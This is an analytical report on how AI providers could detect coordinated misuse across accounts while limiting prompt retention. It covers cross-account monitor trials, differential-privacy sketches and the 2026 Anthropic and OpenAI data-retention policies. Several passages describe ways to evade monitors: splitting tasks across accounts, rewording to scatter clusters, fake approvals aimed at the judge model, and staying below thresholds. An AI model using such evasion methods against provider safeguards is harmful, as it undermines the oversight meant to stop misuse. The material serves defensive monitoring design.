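Anonymous credentials protect privacy best. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a credential that a user can present a fixed number of times without the service being able to link the uses. An issuer could check a person's identity once and then provide a credential for, say, 50 requests a day. The AI provider would learn only that each request came from someone entitled to make it.

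That would limit bulk distillation, but a task with four parts needs only four requests. The credential would also hide that all four came from the same person. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, notes that anonymous authentication is incompatible with abuse controls that depend on knowing who the abuser is. A provider could not keep a list of banned users, for instance.

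The technology is also unfinished. According to IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the working group abandoned this design in July 2026 because it could not find an attractive version that kept uses unlinkable even against quantum computers. IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026) describes an alternative in which each credential starts with a number of credits.

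A credential could instead give each verified person one permanent pseudonym at each provider. The provider could then link all of that person's requests without learning their name, which would make splitting a task across accounts much harder. But a year of prompts under one pseudonym would often reveal who wrote them, so the provider would have to guard that history almost as carefully as the name.

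## What trials of cross-account monitors found

A provider that doesn't want to check identities or charge for accounts has to rely on what it can learn from its traffic. Since 2025, several research teams have tested monitors that store information about earlier requests, mostly on simulated attacks. All the monitors caught misuse that checking each request separately would miss, but at their false positive rates, a large provider would get more false alarms than it could handle.

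### How the online monitor works

The cross-account monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026 is the closest to a working system. It handles each request in five steps:

1. A language model reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A program computes an embedding of the conversation and compares it with the centres of the existing clusters. If one is similar enough, the conversation joins that cluster and moves its centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
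3. The cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, with their scores and session numbers, and drops exact duplicates.
4. The program checks whether to call a second language model, the judge. It does so if the new conversation has a high score, or if the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set threshold.
5. The judge reads the new conversation together with the most suspicious earlier ones and allows or refuses the request.

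The fourth step adds up weak evidence from related requests. Suppose an ordinary monitor blocks any request that scores above 0.7. If five accounts sent related requests that scored 0.4 each, it would allow all five. Those scores add up to 2.0, so the online monitor, with a cluster threshold of 1.8, would send the next related request to the judge.

Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. About 99 percent of requests took only slightly longer than with an ordinary monitor, while the slowest 1 percent included those that waited for the judge. If a provider with a billion daily prompts sent 1 percent of them to the judge, the judge would have to read ten million sets of conversations a day.

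### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues had one model split hacking exercises, which they treated as forbidden for the test, into small jobs that looked like ordinary engineering work. Each job went to a separate account. They mixed these conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones from coding agents and web chats. For comparison, an ordinary monitor used the same language model but read one conversation at a time.

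| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Harmless conversations refused | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Cross-account | 2.35 to 3.09 percent | 81.1 to 87.2 percent |
| 10 | Ordinary | 2.72 percent | 75.0 percent |
| 100 | Cross-account | 1.47 percent | 65.8 percent |
| 100 | Ordinary | 1.47 percent | 55 percent |
| 100 | Cross-account, more sensitive | 4.30 percent | 85.0 percent |
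| 100 | Ordinary, more sensitive | 9.01 percent | 85.0 percent |

The team tested the same 50 attacks five times, each time with new samples of harmless traffic. The 11-point lead with 100 times as much harmless traffic therefore amounts to about five attacks.

The online monitor also stopped attacks earlier. At its more sensitive setting, 99 percent of campaigns completed at most 25.4 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3 percent of campaigns. These figures may depend more on how long the missed campaigns were than on how quickly the monitors acted, because both monitors missed far more than 1 percent of campaigns and each missed campaign counts at its full length.

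The advantage over an ordinary monitor narrows as harmless traffic grows, and this test's ratio of 100 to 1 is still far below real conditions. The invented campaign makes up one prompt in 100,000. A first filter could at best raise its share to about one in 110, close to the test's ratio. But the harmless prompts that pass such a filter look the most suspicious, so they would probably cause more false positives than ordinary coding conversations.

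### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, open new sessions and reset the monitor's memory. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs.

The testers found that renaming files or rewording a task could scatter related requests over neighbouring clusters, which delayed the call to the judge. The final version therefore checks several related clusters for each request. The testers also found that ambiguous conversations stayed in memory too long and caused refusals of harmless requests. Removing duplicates and showing the judge only the most suspicious conversations reduced this problem.

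The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who write them tend to reuse variants of the same prompt, even after switching accounts. It flagged these attempts more often as related ones accumulated across sessions. Some testers tried to mislead the judge with text such as fake approvals, and the monitor caught them in 82 percent of 644 sessions.

### What the monitor would lose without the text

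Most parts of this design could work without stored prompts, but the judge could not.

| Part | What it keeps | Could it work without stored text? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion score | A number for each conversation | Yes, if the model scores the conversation before the provider deletes it |
| Clusters | A centre for each cluster | Yes, but a new centre can reveal one conversation |
| Duplicate check | A hash of each conversation | Yes, with a secret key |
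| Accumulated evidence | The highest scores and their session numbers | Yes, with a count of the accounts whose scores are high |
| Judge | The text of the most suspicious conversations | No |

Cluster centres are a privacy risk because each one is the embedding of the conversation that started the cluster, and a thief may be able to reconstruct much of the conversation's text from it. The provider could avoid this by choosing fixed centres from public text, but these would fit new kinds of misuse less well.

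A text-free version could score and cluster each conversation, delete the text and the embedding, and raise an alarm when the number of different accounts with high scores in a cluster passed a threshold. But it could not check whether the requests fit together. The judge's instructions tell it to look for sessions that together form an attack, and not to refuse a request merely because it mentions vulnerabilities, hacking competitions or patches. If 30 students on a security course asked suspicious-looking questions in the same week, a text-free monitor would record only that 30 accounts had high scores. The published results are for the whole system, so they don't show how many more mistakes the counts alone would make.

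Adding differential privacy would hide most campaigns as small as the ones in this test. Brown and colleagues list versions of the attack that used 3 to 20 helpers per task. With an epsilon of 1 and the earlier limit of one false alarm per 100 million checks, a monitor would detect a campaign of ten accounts at most 0.02 percent of the time.

As a compromise, the provider could keep only the most suspicious conversations for a day or so in sealed hardware that also runs the judge. Customers with zero data retention would have to accept this exception.

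Nobody appears to have published a test of a differentially private sketch for detecting coordinated misuse of AI models. Holland tested private sketches on internet traffic, and Khilar tested monitors without privacy noise on real chat messages. The nearest test is of BinaryShield, which searches for known attacks and doesn't count accounts. Gill and colleagues leave it to future research to add noise to totals instead of to each fingerprint. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) only proposes a text-free design for catching theft of a model through its answers. The design would count each user's suspicious tokens separately, under a pseudonym that changes regularly, and review users whose counts passed a limit.

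### Monitors with other kinds of memory

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested how much it helps a monitor to remember one user's earlier prompts. They wrote questions about biology and cybersecurity that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong, then had a weak model split them into harmless-looking parts. For each user, the monitor kept up to 30 prompts with the highest harm scores, so an attacker couldn't push the evidence out of memory just by sending many harmless ones.

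With Llama-3-70B as the judge, this memory raised the monitor's ranking score from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. A smaller model trained on similar attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in harmless prompts still caused many more false positives. The test also assumed that the provider could trace every prompt to one user, so it doesn't show what happens when an operator changes accounts.

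Keeping more text does not necessarily help. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a model that read the full log of all sessions with one that read only the 50 most suspicious entries. The full-log model's detection rate fell by about half on a harder set of attacks, in which softer wording hid the purpose of each message, even though the log fitted easily into its context window. Only the 50-entry model performed well on both sets. The test used just 54 scenarios per set and judges from a single model family, but it suggests that a provider can discard most of the text without losing the evidence.

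The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues also tests monitors on one conversation at a time. It compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 conversations. At a false positive rate of at most 10 percent, most of the main configurations flagged 78 to 96 percent of the conversations with a split task. But the first alarm came within the harm window (from the first harmful commitment to the finished task) in only 14 to 50 percent of all split-task conversations. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparation that caused no harm. When the agent refused the first harmful step, most monitors still flagged 28 to 48 percent of the conversations. A cross-account monitor that adds up scores from these monitors would therefore count many requests that the model had already refused.

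*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed for a provider that cannot trust any account information. It uses an embedding model trained to place parts of the same harmful task close together, even when their subjects differ. For example, the model might place a question about overloaded circuits near one about old wiring, because both could help an arsonist.

For each request, TwinGate first uses an ordinary embedding to look for an almost identical earlier request. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision, which prevents a popular harmless question from looking like a campaign. Otherwise it searches with the specially trained embedding and blocks the request if any earlier one is close enough. It caught at least one part of about 77 percent of harmful tasks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests. On average, the first block came at position 2.65,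 after the attacker had received one or two answers. TwinGate reduced an automated attacker's success rate from 99 percent to 9 percent, or to 18 percent when the attacker could use the monitor's exact settings to plan its wording.

These figures probably overstate how well TwinGate would work in practice. Sun and colleagues took their harmless requests from general collections and removed everything that a safety filter flagged, including many of the legitimate questions about security or chemistry that a monitor is most likely to misjudge. The test data was also only about a tenth of a collection of 3.62 million requests, while the hypothetical provider receives a billion a day. Because a single match is enough to block a request, wrongful blocks should become more common as the memory grows.

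TwinGate stores embeddings instead of text, which protects users' privacy only weakly. One graphics processor could search six million stored requests, or about nine minutes of the hypothetical provider's traffic. Detection held up when the system merged similar requests and stored only a quarter as many entries. The hypothetical provider would still have to store 250 million entries for each day of traffic it kept.

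Bulk harvesting can be detected differently, by looking for a change in the whole mix of requests. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compared the embeddings of windows of 1,500 requests with those of earlier harmless traffic, and set the threshold without using any attack data. The monitor wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of harmless windows. It caught every attack that made up a quarter or more of a window, 93.7 percent of those that made up a tenth, and 59 percent of those that made up a twentieth, or 75 requests. A typical window at the invented provider, however, would contain none of the campaign's prompts.

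Changes in harmless traffic also make this method less reliable. When Khilar ran the same statistical test on real chat traffic, with a threshold meant to give a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the actual rate was 11.6 percent.

### False alarms at the invented provider

These tests define false positives differently, so their rates are hard to compare. This table converts the rates into daily numbers for the invented provider, assuming each of its 100 million accounts has one ten-prompt conversation a day.

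| Monitor | What one false alarm covers | Reported rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 100 times as much harmless traffic | One conversation | 1.47 percent | 1.47 million |
| The same, more sensitive | One conversation | 4.30 percent | 4.3 million |
| Sun and colleagues | One request | Under 0.2 percent | Up to 2 million |
| Liu and colleagues | A window of 1,500 requests | 0.3 percent | 2,000 |
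| Khilar | One week of requests from up to 364 accounts | About 2 percent | About 800 |

The first three rows count automatic refusals, which need no staff but which customers would notice. If 1.47 percent of conversations met wrongful refusals at random, a customer with one conversation a day would have a 36 percent chance of at least one in a month.

If staff had to review every alarm and had time for ten false ones a day, the false-alarm rate would have to be one in ten million conversations, about 147,000 times lower. One of the larger simulations used 27,200 harmless conversations, which is too few to establish such a rate. Even with no false alarms, a test of that size would show only that the true rate was probably below one in 9,000.

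The last two rows look better because each alarm covers many accounts. At 800 alarms a day and 364 accounts per alarm, nearly 300,000 accounts would come under suspicion each day. The groups would also be too small to reveal the campaign. 100 million accounts would form about 275,000 groups of 364, so if the division were random, nearly all of the campaign's 500 accounts would be in groups with no other campaign accounts. In Khilar's main tests, the campaign made up 14 to 50 percent of each group. At 2.5 percent or less, no method both detected campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate.

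### How to test a private monitor

A useful test needs the provider's own traffic, because harmless coordination differs between services and changes over time. A provider that deletes prompts can't replay last month's traffic, but it can still test its counts. Count-Min and CountSketch tables are sums, so the provider can make one noisy table for a real day and add any number of invented campaigns to it. This doesn't reduce users' privacy any further, because the invented campaigns contain none of their data. The invented prompts have to go through the same filter and labelling program as the real ones before the provider destroys that day's keys.

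The provider should not remove difficult cases from the harmless traffic. Khilar found that a harmless group running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off one monitor in about 80 percent of weeks, as often as real distillation did. Azarafrooz reports false alarms separately for ordinary harmless traffic and harmless traffic that resembles an attack, so many easy cases cannot hide poor results on the hard ones.

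The designer should set every threshold on earlier traffic, then run the monitor once on later traffic not used in the design. Khilar set aside 17 weeks of traffic for this purpose and wrote down predictions before each experiment. Of the 184 predictions, 74 were wrong. Choosing thresholds after seeing the test results makes a monitor look better than it is. When Pramod and colleagues fixed their thresholds beforehand, the share of split-task conversations with a first alarm inside the harm window fell by about 12 percentage points on average for one model. At least one test campaign should start slowly during the weeks used to set the thresholds, because a slow start in that period sharply reduced detection for every method Khilar tried.

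Trial results should give false alarms per day and the share of harmless accounts affected, and should allow for many checks failing together on the same day. Khilar had no false alarms in 960 windows, but those windows came from only 24 weeks. The true rate is therefore probably below 12 percent, and a limit of 0.3 percent would be justified only if the windows were independent. By the same reasoning, a provider would need about 300 days without a false alarm to support a claim of at most one in 100 days.

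The campaigns should vary in size and in how the operator spreads them:

| Test campaign | Accounts | Prompts per account per day | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 20 | Paraphrases of one request |
| The invented campaign | 500 | 20 | Paraphrases of one request |
| Spread over requests | 500 | 20 | Ten different requests, each from 50 accounts |
| Spread over accounts | 4,000 | 2 | Paraphrases of one request |
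| Disposable accounts | 500 new ones each day | 20 | Paraphrases of one request |
| Split task | 4 | 1 | Four unlike requests |

The fourth campaign has the same numbers of accounts and prompts as the one OpenAI saw in July 2026. The split task should go undetected if harmless users often ask for the same parts. If the monitor detects it, the test traffic probably contains too few of those harmless requests.

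Each campaign should appear on many different days. If the monitor detects it on 45 of 50 days, the true detection rate is probably between 79 and 96 percent. The provider should also run the monitor on the same day's traffic without the campaign, and count a detection only if the alarm disappears.

A similar comparison can show whether the monitor recognises a campaign's accounts or just flags active ones. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, added fake ratings to old Amazon reviews and gave each fake account a harmless twin that was active on the same products at the same times. Activity counts could not distinguish the fake accounts from their twins. A method based on how unusual each product's ratings were achieved a ranking score of 0.744. In a related test, the method did no better than chance when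 each account took part only once, which is why the table includes disposable accounts.

For every detected campaign, the provider should record how many answers the operator received before the alarm and how many of the operator's accounts the alarm helped find. In one of Khilar's tests, at least 94 percent of the flagged accounts belonged to the campaign, but they included only 12 to 31 percent of the campaign's accounts.

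The provider should run the same test on three versions of the monitor: one that reads the full text, one that uses exact counts, and one that uses private counts, which have noise added. Comparing the first two shows how much performance is lost by deleting the text, and comparing the last two shows how much is lost by adding noise. Outside testers should also try to evade the private version, knowing its design but not its secret keys. Like a real operator, they should learn about its decisions only through refusals and bans.

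## From an alarm to the accounts behind it

A reviewer learns only a count from a sketch's alarm, for example that about 500 more accounts than usual sent item 482,113 yesterday. The reviewer also needs to know who those accounts are and what they asked for, but the provider has deleted the prompts, and a HyperLogLog contains no list of the accounts it has counted. Someone with the key could test each of the invented provider's 100 million accounts by checking whether adding it would change the HyperLogLog. The campaign's accounts would leave it unchanged, but with 256 registers, so would about 65 million innocent accounts.

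A list of the accounts that sent the item would not be enough either. If 10,000 harmless accounts send it on a normal day and the campaign adds 500, 95 percent of the accounts on the list are harmless. Suppose the provider looks only at accounts opened in the past week, which include all of the campaign's accounts and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The list shrinks to 600 accounts, 100 of them harmless, so if the provider banned them all, one ban in six would still be wrong.

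A provider can get from the alarm to the text and the accounts in several ways:

| Method | Delay after the alarm | What someone keeps | Who can open it | How an innocent user can contest a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the item from now on | Minutes to hours, with nothing from before the alarm | Text and accounts for one item | The provider's reviewers | With the recorded text |
| Encrypted buffer | Minutes | Everyone's text, for days or weeks | Whoever holds the keys | With the stored text, until it expires |
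| Account numbers behind a threshold | Minutes | Hidden account numbers, no text | The provider, once enough accounts have sent the item | With the user's own copy of the prompt |
| Logs with the customer | However long the customer's staff take | Full text, in the customer's storage | The customer, and the provider's scanning software | Through the customer |

### Recording the item from now on

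After an alarm, the provider can put the item's label on a watch list. The program that labels prompts then saves the text and account number of each new prompt that matches, and deletes everything else as before. If the key changes daily, the provider has to keep yesterday's key to recognise the item today.

This works quickly if the campaign continues. The invented campaign sends 10,000 prompts a day, or about 417 an hour. If each prompt comes from a random one of its 500 accounts, the provider would record about 280 accounts within an hour and 460 within three. It would record none if the operator had already stopped, and would miss any account the operator used only before the alarm.

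One false alarm could put 9,000 students' names beside their questions. To limit this harm, the provider can first save only 50 prompts, without account numbers, which takes about seven minutes at the campaign's rate. If the prompts turn out to be a homework question, the provider deletes them and takes the item off the list.

OpenAI has a similar rule, called Safety Retention, that applies to customers rather than individual items. OpenAI normally lets approved customers keep their text out of its logs, but it can withdraw this for a particular customer and model to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI gives the customer written notice in advance, which lets an innocent customer object before any recording starts but also warns an operator of coordinated misuse.

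### A short encrypted buffer

A buffer of recent prompts lets reviewers look back at the traffic behind an alarm. The buffer has to span the whole period the monitor covers, so a daily count needs little more than a day of prompts, while a monitor that adds up 30 days of counts needs 30 days. At an assumed 20 KB per prompt and answer, 30 days of the invented provider's traffic would take about 600 TB, which a company of that size could afford to store.

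The greater problem is that the buffer contains everyone's text. Identity-based encryption can limit what an alarm exposes. A program encrypts each entry, including the account number, using the item's label and a public number. Only the holder of a master key can compute the key that decrypts entries with that label. After an alarm about item 482,113, the holder would release only that item's key.

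If the provider's staff hold the master key, the encryption mainly protects users against outside thieves. An independent organisation could hold the key instead, and its records would show how often the provider looked at decrypted data.

A court can order a company to keep buffered data for longer than planned. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a 2025 court order in a copyright suit by The New York Times. The order required OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. OpenAI said its zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

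### Account numbers behind a threshold

A threshold scheme like STAR, which hides a label until enough accounts have sent it, could also hide account numbers. With each prompt, the program would store the encrypted account number and one share of the label's key. Shares from 500 different accounts would be enough to recover the key and decrypt their account numbers. The program would have to compute each share from the account number, so that an account sending the same label 500 times would still contribute only one share.

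The provider would then learn who had sent the item before the alarm, without having stored anyone's text. But it would not know whether the item was harmful, and the scheme would expose 9,000 students as readily as 500 fraudsters. The scheme works better combined with the sample of 50 new prompts, which contains text but no accounts. To make sure someone reads the sample first, an independent organisation could hold a second key that the provider also needs to open the account numbers.

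An operator could stay below the threshold by using ten wordings, each sent from 50 accounts. A lower threshold would catch this but would also expose the senders of many more harmless items.

### Leaving the logs with the customer

Large customers can store their own logs and let the provider's software scan them. The customer's security staff receive the alerts, can read the logged text, and know which employee or program sent it, so they can often settle a false alarm with one phone call.

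This arrangement works when a thief has stolen a company's login credentials, because the company wants to find the thief. It fails when the operator is the customer, who would be reviewing the evidence against itself and could delete it. The provider could detect deletions without keeping text by maintaining a running hash for each customer, computed from each new log entry and the previous hash. If the customer later changed or removed an entry, the log would no longer produce the same final hash.

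### Contesting a decision

Users can contest a ban only if they know why the provider imposed it. But a precise reason, such as the item and the day, helps an operator learn what the monitor detects. One compromise is to tell every banned user the general category and period, and to give more detail to users who verify their identity.

When the provider has kept no text, users can offer their own chat history as evidence. The user submits the prompt and the provider recomputes its label. If the labels match, the prompt could be the one the monitor counted. The provider has to keep that day's key until the deadline for appeals, so the table stays vulnerable to guessing until then. The check is much weaker for clusters than for exact hashes, because an operator could submit a different, harmless prompt from the same cluster.

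Even the right text may prove little, because each prompt in a campaign can look ordinary. A consultant whose data-analysis prompt resembles a distiller's has to explain why they sent it, because the prompt alone doesn't show that. Before banning an account, a provider should have separate evidence about it, such as a payment card shared with dozens of other accounts. With weaker evidence, it could slow the account down while a person investigates. If the provider clears the user, it should also delete the record of the suspicion so that it doesn't count against them in a later alarm.

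### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In 2026 the two largest American AI developers had to choose among these designs in public. Anthropic first chose the buffer. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, it announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. This changed nothing for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. But it overrode business customers' existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted.

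Anthropic justified the rule by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. Anthropic also mentioned espionage and data extortion. A sketch with similarity labels could probably detect many of the jailbreaking attempts without stored text, since they are variations of one prompt. Espionage is a better argument for keeping text, because it can involve many different tasks that make sense only when someone reads them together.

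Under the June rule, approved Anthropic staff could read a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Their tools prevented copying, and a log they could not alter recorded every access. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it was part of a safety investigation or the law required otherwise.

A later version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, makes a broader exception for anything the automated systems have flagged, while Anthropic's *Covered Models* still refers to an investigation. ("Covered models" are those Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards.) The difference matters to innocent users because Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.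 Under the broader wording, a single false alarm might be enough to extend retention from 30 days to two years.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, would not run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its secret questions. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*, Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, so it could not easily ignore them.

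### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its alternative on 19 August. It agreed that some serious risks, such as coordination between accounts, show only across several interactions. But it promised to keep offering zero retention for its most capable models.

With Private Safety Processing, the text stays in storage that the customer controls, and OpenAI's automated systems scan it there. When they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can act on that information, but its staff see the text only if the customer shares it, for example to appeal.

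The August announcement also described an option to store the text at OpenAI, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's current rules for API data include a version of this option called Private Retention, which OpenAI can impose on particular customers after giving written notice. OpenAI keeps these customers' text in encrypted logs, and its staff may not read it unless the law requires them to. The rules do not specify who holds the keys and refer customers to a technical white paper for details.

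All these arrangements are exceptions that OpenAI has to approve. By default, its API logs may include prompts and answers, which it keeps for up to 30 days. Before September, the companies therefore differed mainly in whether a large customer could opt out when using the strongest models.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic changed its approach on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system the company developed with more than 100 customers, including every American bank whose failure could endanger the global financial system. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems scan a "rolling window" of this traffic for signs of stolen credentials and for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons. They send any alerts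 to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but cloud companies bill customers for storing, reading, writing and transferring the data.

Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible companies use Fable with zero retention for their own internal applications. This was a concession, because Anthropic considers it insufficient to analyse each interaction separately and discard it immediately. Presumably it thought that established companies using the model internally posed less risk than services open to outsiders. It reserved the right to withdraw the arrangement in response to misuse.

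The first customers began using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 23 November. They must keep prompts and answers on their own servers for 30 days, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). The June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

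This table compares the companies' published terms in late November 2026. A dash marks a detail that those terms leave out.

| Arrangement | Where the text is | How long | Whose keys | What the company's staff can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard rule for its strongest models | Anthropic or the cloud platform | At least 30 days | The customer's, if it is eligible and opts in | Text, through logged access |
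| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | 30 days | The customer's | No text, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| OpenAI, standard API | OpenAI | Up to 30 days | – | Text |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | – | – | Category and severity of alerts |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | – | – | No text, unless the law requires it |
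| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI | – | – | Text that classifiers flag |

Both companies' announcements describe software that reads stored text, so privacy depends on who controls the storage and who sees the results. Neither announcement mentions sketches or differential privacy.

### Whether this is still zero retention

The simplest objection is that a customer who must store data for 30 days does not have zero retention. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention Now Includes Storing Data* (2026), written by language models, argues that Anthropic has changed the term's meaning from no storage to storage that the customer controls. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* adds that a company's systems can still read data that its employees are kept from seeing. Software has to decrypt text to scan it, wherever the text is stored.

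The companies reply that the text stays under the customer's control, as many customers wanted. Anthropic's announcement quotes Wells Fargo as saying that the system gives it "exactly what we asked for". Anthropic chose which statements to publish, but a bank has good reasons to prefer its own storage. It already protects records of this kind, and storing the text itself means that no additional company holds its clients' data.

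Customer storage protects the text from a thief who breaks into the provider's log archive. It protects the text less from courts, which can order the customer to produce the log. Neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI provider could also obtain the log.

The people who write the prompts may even be worse off, because with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards their employer holds both the log and the key. An employee who asks how to report the firm for fraud might reasonably fear the employer more than Anthropic. Many employers could already record what staff type, but this system requires them to keep a copy. Differential privacy would protect the employee better, because neither the employer nor Anthropic would need a readable log to measure a surge.

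### The work of reviewing alerts

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers at regulated companies that "the alert queue is now yours to staff". A company whose 10,000 employees each send ten prompts a day would get 50 alerts a day if the system flagged 0.05 percent of prompts, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for a different classifier. Reviewing those alerts at ten minutes each would take one person a little over eight hours.

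Anthropic replies that customers asked to do this work themselves. Lawyers, banks and drug companies have strict rules about who may see certain information, and their own reviewers have the necessary training and clearance. That is a good answer for a large bank with a security department, but a small firm may have nobody who can tell a cyberattack from an unusual programming task.

Self-review also creates a conflict of interest. A company might dismiss an alert about a profitable client or its own management. Anthropic's announcement does not specify whether Anthropic learns of alerts that the customer dismisses. OpenAI's design handles this better because OpenAI receives the category and severity whatever the customer decides.

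OpenAI's staff, however, have to act without seeing the evidence. If a signal marks a customer's activity as a severe cyber risk, staff cannot check whether the classifier misread an authorised security test. The customer can correct the mistake by sharing the text, but then gives up the privacy it chose the system to protect. An individual user is in a weaker position, because the customer holds the log and decides whether to appeal.

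### Checking the signal

Customers do not set the rules for these alerts. Forrester noted in its analysis of Fable 5 that Anthropic alone decides the scope and sensitivity of its guardrails, with no real public governance. In early September, DeepLearning.AI found that neither company had disclosed its exact criteria for unsafe activity or published an independent audit of its design.

In response, Anthropic published a white paper on its June policy, and OpenAI's data rules now refer to one on Private Safety Processing. A white paper can explain how the system is supposed to work, but outsiders need access to the running software to confirm that it returns only a category and a severity. Sealed hardware that runs published code would be one way to provide that access.

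Customers can test part of the system themselves. With the provider's agreement, a company could insert invented misuse into its own traffic, along with harmless cases that look like misuse, such as authorised security tests, and record which ones raise an alert. This would measure errors on those examples, but it would not show whether the software sends other information to the provider.

### Campaigns that span several customers

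Both companies say their systems are needed to connect evidence across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement how the software would connect different customers' logs. Suppose someone steals credentials from 50 companies and runs the invented campaign through ten accounts at each. Each company's log would contain 200 of the campaign's prompts a day. Colleagues who send the same prompt are usually sharing a template, so nothing in a single company's log would look wrong unless the prompts themselves were suspicious. If the operator instead used one account at each of 500 companies, no log would show the same prompt coming from several accounts.

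OpenAI could count the signals that it receives. If it had 5,000 customers, each with a 2 percent chance of a harmless cyber alert on any day, it would receive about 100 such alerts a day, typically varying by about ten. If the campaign triggered an alert at all 50 companies, the total would rise to about 150, five standard deviations above normal. But OpenAI would not know which 50 alerts came from the campaign, and a campaign of ordinary-looking prompts might not trigger any. Under Anthropic's design, the alerts go to 50 separate security teams, and each would have to recognise its own small part of the campaign.

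A sketch could supply the missing connection. Even when the customer stores the log, the provider's machines process every prompt to answer it. They could label each prompt at that moment and add the label to one table for all customers, without keeping any text. If the table showed a surge in a label, the provider could send that label to the scanning software at each customer. The software would search the local log and show any matches to that customer's reviewers, who could then report whether the prompts were harmful and whether someone had stolen the accounts.

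The noise should go into the combined table only once. With an epsilon of 1 and up to 20 items per account, the monitor could then detect a campaign of about 200 accounts. If 5,000 customers each added the same amount of noise to their own tables, the noise in the total would be about 71 times as large, and a campaign would need more than 14,000 accounts to be detected.

Such a table might require changes to some contracts. In describing its default logs, OpenAI distinguishes customer content, such as prompts, from data derived from it, such as classifier results. Zero retention keeps the customer content out of the logs. The wording may allow a noisy count, but a customer's lawyers could reasonably object that a label computed from a prompt is still information about the prompt.

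People who use a model through a large platform would still be hard to count. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers to other companies, says in Anthropic's announcement that with the new system "customer data and identities never leave our side". If thousands of people reach Claude through one such platform, Anthropic may see them as a single account. The chikungunya researchers also reached Claude through a shared platform. A platform would have to attach a different pseudonym to each user's requests for the provider to include such users in a distinct count. The provider would also have to trust the platform not to invent users or merge them.
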